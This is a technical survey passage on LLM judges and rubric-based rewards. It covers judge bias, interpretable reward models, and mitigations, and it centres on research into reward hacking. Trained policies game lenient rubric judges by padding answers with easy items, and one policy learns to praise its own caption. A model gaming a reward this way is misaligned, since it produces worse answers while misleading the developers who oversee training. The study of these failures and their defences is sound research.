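The Shapley calculation takes the judge's yes-or-no answers as given, so it shows which "no" caused the report to fail but not why the judge gave that answer. The rest of the checklist could influence an answer, but this effect seems to have been small here. Putting the same criterion in a shorter or longer list changed 2.1% to 3.5% of answers, while simply rerunning the judge changed up to 3.2%.

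### Right choices with the wrong reasons

Many judges write an explanation before choosing between two answers. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared such explanations with those of human experts. They took comparisons from HelpSteer3, had GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate reasons, and kept the examples with three to seven reasons. Another model then matched the judge's reasons to the expert's, using each reason at most once. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the expert's reasons that the judge also gave.

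In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Answer A omits the name and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly choose answer B. o3's stated reasons are the missing name and the excess length, while o3-mini's are B's emojis and a heading that describes B as under 100 characters. Across the benchmark, the two models chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The highest rationale consistency among 19 models was only about 0.4.

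That score doesn't mean 60% of the judges' reasons were wrong, because a judge might notice a real fault that the expert left out, and a judge limited to five reasons can't match all seven of an expert's. More importantly, the score measures whether reasons resemble human ones, not whether they determined the choice. o3 could have picked B for its layout and then found plausible reasons. To test this, a developer could add the name Tips to answer A and shorten the answer to fit the limit. If the missing name and the excess length were o3's real reasons, its preference for B should weaken or disappear.

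Wang and colleagues also trained judges with a reward equal to a score for matching human reasons if the judge chose correctly, and zero otherwise. Rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37%. Compared with training on choices alone, accuracy was 3 points higher on RM-Bench and 7 points higher on JudgeBench. *R-Align* (2026) similarly has a model pick out the decisive reasons in an expert's explanation and check whether the judge's explanation captures them.

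*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses no human explanations. Its method checks whether an explanation is valid and supports the verdict given with it. When several attempts reach the same correct verdict, the method trains the judge to prefer the better-justified ones. This can remove explanations that contradict the verdict, but a coherent explanation may still have had no influence on the verdict.

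### Favouring one's own answers

Applying a rubric to one answer at a time removes some biases, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Length can still sway the judge, because a long answer may contain more text that seems to satisfy a criterion. A developer can test for this by padding answers with reworded copies of their own content, as Zheng and colleagues did, and counting how many verdicts change from no to yes.

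Judges also show self-preference, favoring their own answers, when they grade with rubrics. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often a judge passed criteria that an answer had failed. They divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge makes this mistake twice as often with its own answers.

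They tested 12 judges. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, each criterion was a unit test, so the true verdict was known. HealthBench has no such ground truth, so they used the majority vote of five large judges instead:

| Judge | Verdicts correct, LiveCodeBench | Self-preference ratio, LiveCodeBench | Self-preference ratio, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 5.97 | 1.00 |
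| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.03 | 1.10 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge but had by far the highest ratio, because its few mistakes were concentrated in its own code. This could happen without GPT-5 recognising its own work, since a model that overlooks a bug while writing a program may overlook it again while judging. The effect in training is similar whether or not the judge recognises its own work, because a policy from the judge's model family is rewarded for mistakes that the judge misses.

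In a separate comparison on instruction-following prompts, judges showed much less self-preference when they used rubrics than when they chose between two answers, but about as much as when they gave a single rating. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced this bias but did not remove it.

HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria, which range from factual accuracy to tone and carry different weights. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference changed models' overall scores on HealthBench by up to 10 points. It was stronger for criteria that subtract points, and stronger for topics such as communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy.

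A judge given human-written criteria may still not reach the verdicts a human would, so HealthBench includes a separate set for comparing judges' verdicts with those of physicians. All five judges in the majority vote scored above 0.6 out of 1 on it. Pombal and colleagues say this is within the range that HealthBench's developers consider solid, but a judge scoring in that range could still disagree with physicians often. The self-preference ratios for HealthBench therefore measure how far a judge's verdicts differ from those of other models, which may also be wrong. Physicians also disagree with one another, so a developer should compare a judge's agreement with a physician to the agreement between two physicians on the same criteria.

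### Looking inside the reward model

The rubrics that ARGO fits to a reward model describe its behaviour from the outside and matched about 76% of its choices. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built SARM, a reward model whose score is a sum of features taken from its internal state.

The team first trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that WIMHF uses, on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. In the larger version, it turns the layer's state at the end of a text into about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The team then removed the later layers and trained the rest on a standard dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs to compute

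reward = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_Mw_M

Each z is the strength of a feature in the response, each w is that feature's learned weight, and M is the number of features. The score is calculated from these features, so an active feature with a non-zero weight is certain to affect it, whereas a criterion in a fitted rubric might not.

As in WIMHF, a language model (here GPT-4o) describes each feature from texts that activate it, and its descriptions can be wrong. It described one feature with a positive weight as about communication, privacy and ethical considerations. The published examples for that feature include advice not to request sensitive information by email, but also the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who trusted the feature's short title, "Ethical considerations", might not realise that a polite closing could raise the reward. Another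 feature, labelled derogatory and offensive, activates on a mild joke about people in a bar.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could control the reward by changing the weight of the feature most associated with safety. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while other scores barely changed. This shows that the feature is active mainly on the intended answers, but it doesn't confirm the feature's description, because changing a weight always changes the score wherever that feature is active, whatever it represents. Checking the description requires testing whether how strongly the feature activates changes across new texts that differ only in the quality described.

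Computing the score as a readable sum didn't make SARM less accurate than similar reward models of its time. The larger version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model trained from Llama 3.1 8B, though Skywork-Reward-V2 has since scored higher than both. Starting the autoencoder from random values instead of pretrained ones lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the pretrained features made the model more accurate as well as easier to interpret.

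SARM requires access to the model's internal state and a special training run, while a developer can fit a rubric to any reward model that returns scores. If a fitted rubric suggested that a SARM model rewards friendly closings, the developer could add such a closing to a set of answers and compare the scores before and after. They could then check which features changed and how much each one raised or lowered the reward.

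## What happens when a model is trained against an automated rubric judge

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of answers. Training then shifts the policy toward answers that earn a high reward, including the kinds that the judge overrates. The judge's accuracy on the original set is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy later in training.

### Why test accuracy is too optimistic

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, so it is right 90% of the time on any mixture. If 20% of the policy's answers are good, then out of every 1,000 the judge accepts 180 good answers and 80 bad ones, so 31% of the accepted answers are bad. On harder prompts, where only 5% of answers are good, it accepts 45 good answers and 95 bad ones, so 68% of the accepted answers are bad. Training would then mostly reinforce bad answers, even though the judge is as accurate as before.

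The problem gets worse if the judge's errors follow a pattern. In the earlier case with 20% good answers, suppose the 80 bad answers that passed all contain impressive but irrelevant citations, and the judge accepts any answer that has them. In a simple model of training, the policy's next answers have the same mix as the accepted ones, so 69% are good and 31% are bad. Every bad answer now has the citations, so the judge accepts them all. If it still rejects a random 10% of good answers, its accuracy falls from 90% to 62%, while its acceptance rate rises from 26% to 93%. The share of bad answers then grows every round, and they become the majority after eight more rounds.

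Real training moves in smaller steps, and developers can slow it further by penalising drift from the original model. But the policy still moves towards answers that the judge overrates, so developers have to keep testing the judge on the policy's latest answers.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rising reward can mislead. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may omit something important, so even perfect verdicts can reward a worse answer.

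To measure the first problem, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,800 science prompts, each with its own generated rubric. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts were not used in training.

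Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge accepted now but had rejected at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly accepted criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. The table compares it with the training judge's agreement with the panel on answers from the untrained policy:

| Training run | Agreement before training | Exploitation rate during training |
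|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The two columns measure different things. Newly accepted criteria probably include many borderline cases, and the exploitation rate can rise simply because the policy has run out of real improvements to make. The rewards are clearer evidence of a problem. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score also peaked, at 0.293, then lost about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level. Larger policies, with 14 and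 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge similarly.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria into three groups of similar size. Given the criterion "Explains that CT detects stones of varying sizes and compositions", for example, a judge might accept an answer that mentions only sizes, which meets half the requirement. It might accept one that recommends CT without explaining why, because the reason seems implied. Or it might accept a general remark about CT and kidney disease, which is on topic but doesn't make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

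The researchers also found a way to decide when to stop training without using another judge. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, had it write answers, and measured how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

The gap is usually negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it had seen the rubric. In all four runs, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, whereas the weak judges' rewards peaked at or near the end of training. But the measure treats answers written with the rubric as the target, so it can't show that the rubric is incomplete.

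### When the rubric leaves something out

For the second problem, the researchers took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The same three models therefore reached opposite conclusions, depending on whether they had the rubric. Without it, they gave these average ratings from 1 to 7:

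| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One possible reason is that criteria requiring something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, held 90.2% of the rubrics' total weight, while criteria against errors and unwanted content held only 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the second, down slightly from 51.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the first kind of criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. The extra errors may therefore come mainly from saying more.

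Both results depend on what the judges were asked. The judges without a rubric were still told to rate conciseness and relevance and to mark down an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong". These standards are sensible, but they penalize the changes that the rubric encouraged. The overall rating also fell much less on HealthBench prompts, from 4.64 to 4.41. The panel members are themselves language models, so they may miss the same errors as one another and the training judges.

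### Grouping criteria that must hold together

Mahmoud and colleagues couldn't establish that the missing penalties caused the decline because they did not retrain a policy with more balanced criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation by replacing the weighted sum while leaving the criteria unchanged. With a weighted sum, a policy can make up for missing an urgent referral by adding easy items such as a reminder to drink water.

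The researchers first edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured how the reward changed, in points:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name an extra item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the loss of the most important advice was barely detectable in the weighted sum.

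A protocol-level rubric combines 20 to 30 criteria into two to five broader requirements, such as ruling out an emergency or deciding where the patient should go. Each requirement is a short paragraph ending in a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per paragraph, and the reward is still a weighted sum of the verdicts.

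When a group of criteria passes only if all of them are met, the policy's gain from improving on one criterion depends on how often it meets the others. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the policy meets two of them independently, each with probability p. Raising the chance of meeting the third by 10 percentage points raises the chance of passing the group by 10p² points, which is 8.1 points if p is 0.9 and 0.9 points if p is 0.3. If the score were instead an equally weighted sum of the three criteria, the same improvement would add 3.3 points whatever p is.

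The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B and scored it on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses the detailed criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
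| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

When the policy was trained on the weighted sum, the score that developers usually report rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician-written criteria. Grouping the original criteria helped, while shortening answers alone did not, which supports the explanation that adding up the criteria caused the problem.

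However, protocol-level rubrics recovered only about two fifths of the loss, and the policy still wrote answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Ordinary fine-tuning on high-scoring answers from the same dataset did better, scoring 66.3 for appropriateness, but it lowered accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks in medicine and science.

The new rubric is shorter, but its verdicts are less detailed. If an answer fails a paragraph that combines eight requirements, the verdict doesn't show which one it missed. A developer could also run the original checklist to keep its verdicts, but this would require more judging and might not explain the verdict that set the reward. The single rating is even less detailed because it covers the entire checklist. In this experiment, both ways of making the reward harder to exploit lost some of the explanation that makes rubrics attractive.

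### Improving the criteria before training

Another approach is to look for gaps in the rubric before a policy can exploit them. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues), presented at ICLR 2026, concentrates on errors among the highest-scoring answers. Two judges might each misorder a fifth of the pairs in a test set, one by confusing bad answers with mediocre ones and the other by confusing good answers with excellent ones. As the policy improves, it stops writing bad answers, so the first judge's errors matter less, while the second judge's errors affect a growing share of the comparisons and determine the result of training.

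The method therefore refines criteria by comparing strong answers. For example, two answers about ureter stones might both name the right scan and explain why, so both get full marks under the rubric. If only one notes that pregnant patients usually need ultrasound first, a model can turn that difference into a new criterion. The answers should also be diverse, because comparing them can't reveal an omission they share.

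Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, tested this method alongside their own. This method's refined rubrics favoured the preferred answer in 74.0% of pairs, averaged over nine evaluation sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each kind of rubric, the refined kind raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general instruction benchmark, from 32.9% to 40.0%. After correcting for length, they found a rise only from 30.2% to 31.9%, so longer answers seem to account for much of the gain. The refined criteria remain readable, but finer distinctions can make a rubric longer.

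*Rubric Armor* instead tests the rubric for loopholes and repairs them. One model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. If the judge gives it full marks, a second model, which can't see the rubric, decides whether the answer has a serious fault. If it does, a third model revises the rubric, and the revision is accepted only if it lowers the bad answer's score and passes a review. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row bring no accepted change. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the repaired one adds a criterion about the continent.

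The repaired rubrics favoured the preferred answer in 77.1% of pairs, 3.1 points more than those from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing actual bad answers. In training, RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policies and five measures. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it reached a length-corrected win rate of 33.6%.

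RubricArmor has little effect on readability, since the average rubric for one benchmark grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. Its main expense is the repeated model calls for every prompt. It also requires each criterion to state the facts needed to judge it, so a criterion can contain the model's own solution to the problem. A correct solution helps a weak judge, but a wrong one makes the judge reject correct answers. The attacker, the quality judge and the reviewer were all the same model, so a factual error could pass every check and end up in the rubric. Yang and colleagues describe their evidence of less reward hacking as indirect. It consists of better benchmark results, not a count of exploits during training.

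### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the criteria themselves unchanged but removes a random share of each prompt's criteria from the reward at each training step, keeping at least three. The reward for every answer to a prompt uses the same remaining criteria, so the scores are still comparable.

On average, this doesn't change which answers get the higher reward. Suppose answer A beats answer B only because it meets a single criterion, being well organised. With half the criteria removed, A loses that advantage at about half the steps. An answer that is better on many criteria usually keeps its lead. Training should therefore reinforce a trick aimed at one criterion less steadily than a general improvement, although the researchers offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it explains their results.

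They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score answers to separate benchmark prompts. With the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from Claude on HealthBench-Hard, the hardest part of HealthBench, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score for the same benchmark kept rising, to 72%. The table shows Claude's scores for this policy:

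| Training fields and criteria removed | Highest score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, none | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a better policy than training with dropout through steps 400 to 600. A developer who can afford occasional scores from a stronger judge should use them to stop early, with or without dropout. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, but it only had to score the periodic tests.

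Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than removing none. So did reweighting the criteria with POW3R, though Yang and colleagues used a simplified version of it. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria check for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, which raised Claude's average score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across three policy sizes and both fields.

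Random removal of criteria is the remedy that best preserves the written record. The rubric stays the same, and the judge still gives a verdict on every criterion in one call, so the developer can log the full score without another call. To explain a particular reward, they also need to record which criteria counted at that step. But random removal can't add requirements that are missing from the rubric.

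### Letting a program check what it can

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the rubric criteria for tasks with images into those that a program can check and those that require judgment. When the question is what time a clock shows, a language model copies the time from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model isn't given the correct time, so it can't fill it in when the answer doesn't state it. It isn't given the image either, so it can't credit the policy with something that only the image shows.

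The method also limits how far minor merits can offset serious faults by setting the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Policies trained with the method on three datasets averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 when training checked only the final answer. These gains combine the effect of using a rubric with the effect of protecting it from being gamed. Yu and colleagues also report that program checks and hiding information reduced false acceptances in separate audits.

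When a program can check a criterion, the record becomes easier to verify because a person can see the value taken from the answer. But the final reward is harder to interpret because the method stretches scores within each group of answers to separate them. If all the answers pass a criterion with scores from 0.92 to 0.98, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. An answer with 0.92 on two essential criteria could receive no reward just because the others did slightly better. A developer would need to save both the original and the adjusted scores to explain this.

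### What people checked

People checked some of the judges in these studies, but they did not confirm the main finding that training made answers worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had medical and science experts give about 3,200 verdicts per field on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. On a measure of agreement with the experts that weights passes and failures equally, the panel judges scored 79 to 81 out of 100, the weak training judge 75 to 76, and the strong training judge 80.

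These labels confirm that the weak judge was less accurate, but the strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did. When the panel rejected a criterion that the strong judge had accepted, either could have been right. No expert assessed the trained policy's answers, so the exploitation rates and the preference for the untrained model are based only on other models' judgments.

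In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether answers met them. On existing physician labels, the model scored 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It was furthest behind on criteria for complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57. That gap is a concern when training makes answers much longer. The drop in appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 is too large to dismiss as judge error, but its exact size is uncertain.

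No human confirmed the faults that RubricArmor repaired or the declines measured for Rubric Dropout. In the *PReMISE* audit, people confirmed most of the flagged exploits they checked, but these came from answers a model was asked to write, not from a policy in training.

Asking a second model is not a safe substitute for human checks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two models, without a rubric, to compare answers from the untrained model and the policy trained with a weighted sum. In medicine, both usually preferred the untrained model. In science, leaving out ties and inconsistent choices, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1.2%. A developer who consulted only one of them there would have confidently concluded that training had helped or that it had hurt, depending on which model they chose.

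## How many human labels can be saved at a given reliability

Since other models can't reliably settle whether a judge is right, a rubric-based system keeps needing human labels after its rubric is finished. Its full cost has five parts:

total cost = initial labels or expert hours + rubric generation + judge calls + audit labels + cost of wrong verdicts

The first two often arise only once. Judge calls grow with the number of responses, and audit labels grow with the number of times someone has to check the judge. If a developer learns a reusable rubric from 70 pairs and people then label 300 verdicts at each of ten checkpoints during training, the project uses 3,070 labels, 3,000 of them for audits.

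### What RubiCap's $628 pays for

In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write detailed image captions and published the cost of their rubrics. Five vision-language models first described each image. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared these descriptions with a caption from the model being trained, and treated a detail as correct if at least three of the five descriptions mentioned it. It then wrote yes-or-no criteria for the details the caption missed or got wrong. For 50,000 images, descriptions from GPT-5 and Gemini cost $517.44 and the rubrics cost $110.75, for a total of about $628, or $0.013 per image. The researchers estimate that commercial human annotation costs $5 to $10 per image, which is 400 to 800 times as much.

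These prices are for different products. The $5 to $10 buys a finished caption, for which three annotators describe the image aloud and a language model rewrites what they said, whereas the $0.013 buys a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring captions. The rubric covers only one trainee model's mistakes, so another trainee would need new rubrics, although the developer could reuse the five descriptions.

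The $628 leaves out computing time for the other three models that described the images, which are open-weight. It also leaves out the training run on eight H100 GPUs and the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model that the team ran on its own hardware. The policy wrote four captions for each of 49,500 training images, and the judge checked every criterion separately, which would take 990,000 calls at five criteria per image. The figure also includes no money for people to check the rubrics, so a mistake shared by any three of the five models would become a criterion. The human estimate has no breakdown, so it's unclear how much pays for quality control.

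A fairer comparison would be with rubrics written by people. Huang and colleagues say that annotators find writing criteria harder than writing captions, but they give no price, and public prices for expert-written rubrics are scarce, so the estimates here use assumed rates. If an expert charges $100 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each prompt, rubrics for 50,000 prompts would cost $1.25 million. A single reusable rubric that took the same expert two 40-hour weeks would cost $8,000.

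Wrong verdicts can cost more than everything else because they can ruin a training run. In one of the baselines, a judge rated each caption from 0 to 10 against a reference caption, with no rubric. The 3-billion-parameter policy learned to praise its own caption instead of describing the image. According to GPT-4.1, its captions beat the untrained model's only 7.8% of the time, so training had made them worse.

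### Correcting many verdicts with a small sample

Audit labels are most useful when the developer wants to know an average, such as the share of a policy's answers that meet a criterion. Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's verdicts on all the answers with human labels on a random few:

estimate = judge's mean on all answers + mean of (human − judge) on the labelled answers

If the judge passes 71% of 10,000 answers, and people pass 4 percentage points fewer than the judge in the labelled sample, the estimate is 67%. A judge that is too lenient on average therefore does not bias the estimate, as long as people label a random sample of the answers it judged.

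The estimate still has a margin of error, because the average difference in a small sample varies by chance. If the judge is poor, this difference can vary more than the human labels themselves, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge. PPI++, which Fiedler tested on MMLU-Pro, avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ between ignoring it (0) and trusting the formula above fully (1). Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, set out the calculation. With n human labels and unlimited judge calls, the variance of the estimate is

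[Var(human) − 2λ Cov(human, judge) + λ² Var(judge)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(human, judge) / Var(judge), and substituting that value gives

(1 − ρ²) × Var(human) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the human and judge scores. Without a judge, the variance is Var(human) / n, so the same precision now takes only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the labels. The last column of the table gives the accuracy a judge needs to reach each correlation if half the answers are good and it makes both kinds of mistake equally often:

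| Correlation ρ | Labels still needed | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 95% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 97.5% |

A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the labels, and cutting them tenfold requires a correlation of about 0.95. The saving is smaller when judge calls are limited. It is half as large if the judge scores only as many extra answers as people label.

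When most answers are good, a judge's rate of agreement with people doesn't reliably show how many labels it can save. Suppose 90% of answers are good and a judge passes a random 90% of them. It agrees with people 82% of the time and its average is right, but its correlation with them is zero, so it saves no labels. The judge that looked for invented citations in an earlier example agrees with people 89% of the time, but its correlation with them is only 0.56. With optimal weighting, it would reduce the margin of error with 200 human labels from about ±4.2 points to ±3.5.

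### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues (ICLR 2025, revised January 2026) proved that a judge often can't save more than half the labels. Their main result assumes that human and judge scores are both yes or no, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate must be unbiased. It also assumes that the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gets a good score. If the model answers 90% of questions correctly, the judge can agree with people at most 90% of the time. This condition represents a judge that is no more accurate than the model, on tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Under these assumptions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so even unlimited judge calls help no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

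The first step of the proof shows that no unbiased correction method can have lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Three numbers fully describe how the human and judge scores relate: the share of answers that are good, the share of good answers the judge passes, and the share of bad answers it rejects. Dorner and colleagues used these numbers to calculate the Cramér–Rao bound, which is the lowest variance any unbiased estimate can have, and found that it equals the variance of prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

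The second step finds the highest possible correlation. The best case for the judge is to reject every bad answer, so that all its mistakes are rejections of good ones, and to agree with people exactly as often as the model is right. If both rates equal a, then

ρ² = (2a − 1) / (2a)

This approaches 0.5 as a approaches 1. When a is 0.9, for example, the model gets 10% of answers wrong, and the judge rejects those and an equal number of correct answers, so half its rejections are wrong even in this best case. Here ρ² is 0.44, so people still have to label 56% as many answers as they would without the judge.

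The limit also holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge outputs a probability instead of yes or no. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. Reducing the number of human labels tenfold therefore requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the gains were usually smaller than the limit. With yes-or-no scores, the factor exceeded two only when the best models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities raised the factor, but it stayed below two for models about as strong as the judge. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the models they evaluate, and the limit depends on their relative accuracy.

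Rubrics may get around this limit, because a criterion that names the right answer makes judging easier than answering. But the saving shrinks as the policy improves. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the answers that meet a criterion and rejects 90% of those that don't. It saves 64% of the labels when half the policy's answers meet the criterion, but only 25% when 95% do, because most of its rejections are then mistakes.

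### What carries over to training

The theorem applies to estimating a model's average score. It doesn't limit how few labels can train a reward model or produce a rubric, so it doesn't contradict the results with 70 and 256 pairs. A reward model generalises from its labels to new answers, and it can be useful even if its average score is badly biased, as long as it ranks answers correctly.

For the same reason, prediction-powered inference can't repair a reward. It produces one correction for a whole set of answers, and adding the same amount to every reward leaves GRPO's training signal unchanged. To improve the signal, a developer has to correct individual verdicts or change the judge.

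The limit does apply to many audits of a system in training, because the developer is estimating an average. Examples include measuring how often the latest policy really meets a criterion and checking whether a new rubric has raised that rate. Making training labels cheaper does not reduce the cost of these audits.

### Sending only some cases to people

When individual verdicts matter, people can label the cases where the judge is most likely to be wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes such a system for comparing two answers. A cheap model judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system abstains and leaves the pair for a person.

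To measure confidence, the researchers prompt a judge up to five times, each time with a different set of examples of human preferences, and average the probabilities it gives. They then use 500 human labels to set a confidence threshold. Starting at the highest confidence, they count how often the judge disagrees with people in cases above the threshold and calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. They lower the threshold step by step until this limit exceeds the rate the developer will accept. If the developer will accept 15%, 20 disagreements in 200 cases give an upper limit of about 13%, so the researchers can continue. With 26 disagreements, the limit is over 16%, so they stop, even though the observed rate is only 13%.

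The procedure should reach the chosen level of agreement in at least 90% of runs. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the test with newer judges. The table shows results for the original method in both papers, averaged over 1,000 random splits of each dataset:

| Data and target agreement | Judges | Pairs judged automatically | Runs that reached the target |
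|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Jung and colleagues | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 90% | Jung and colleagues | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Jin and colleagues, set 1 | 51.8% | 90.2% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Jin and colleagues, set 2 | 84.8% | 74.0% |
| HH-RLHF, 85% | Jin and colleagues, set 1 | 31.0% | 46.9% |
| HH-RLHF, 85% | Jin and colleagues, set 2 | 42.5% | 37.0% |

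In the first row, the system would leave 3,680 of 10,000 new pairs to people. The 500 labels for the threshold bring the total to 4,180, a saving of 58%. But the judges would disagree with people on roughly 900 of the 6,320 pairs they handle. Some of those pairs may have no clear answer. People agreed with each other less often on the pairs the system left to them (81.5%) than on the others (90.2%), so the system's confidence reflects how debatable a case is.

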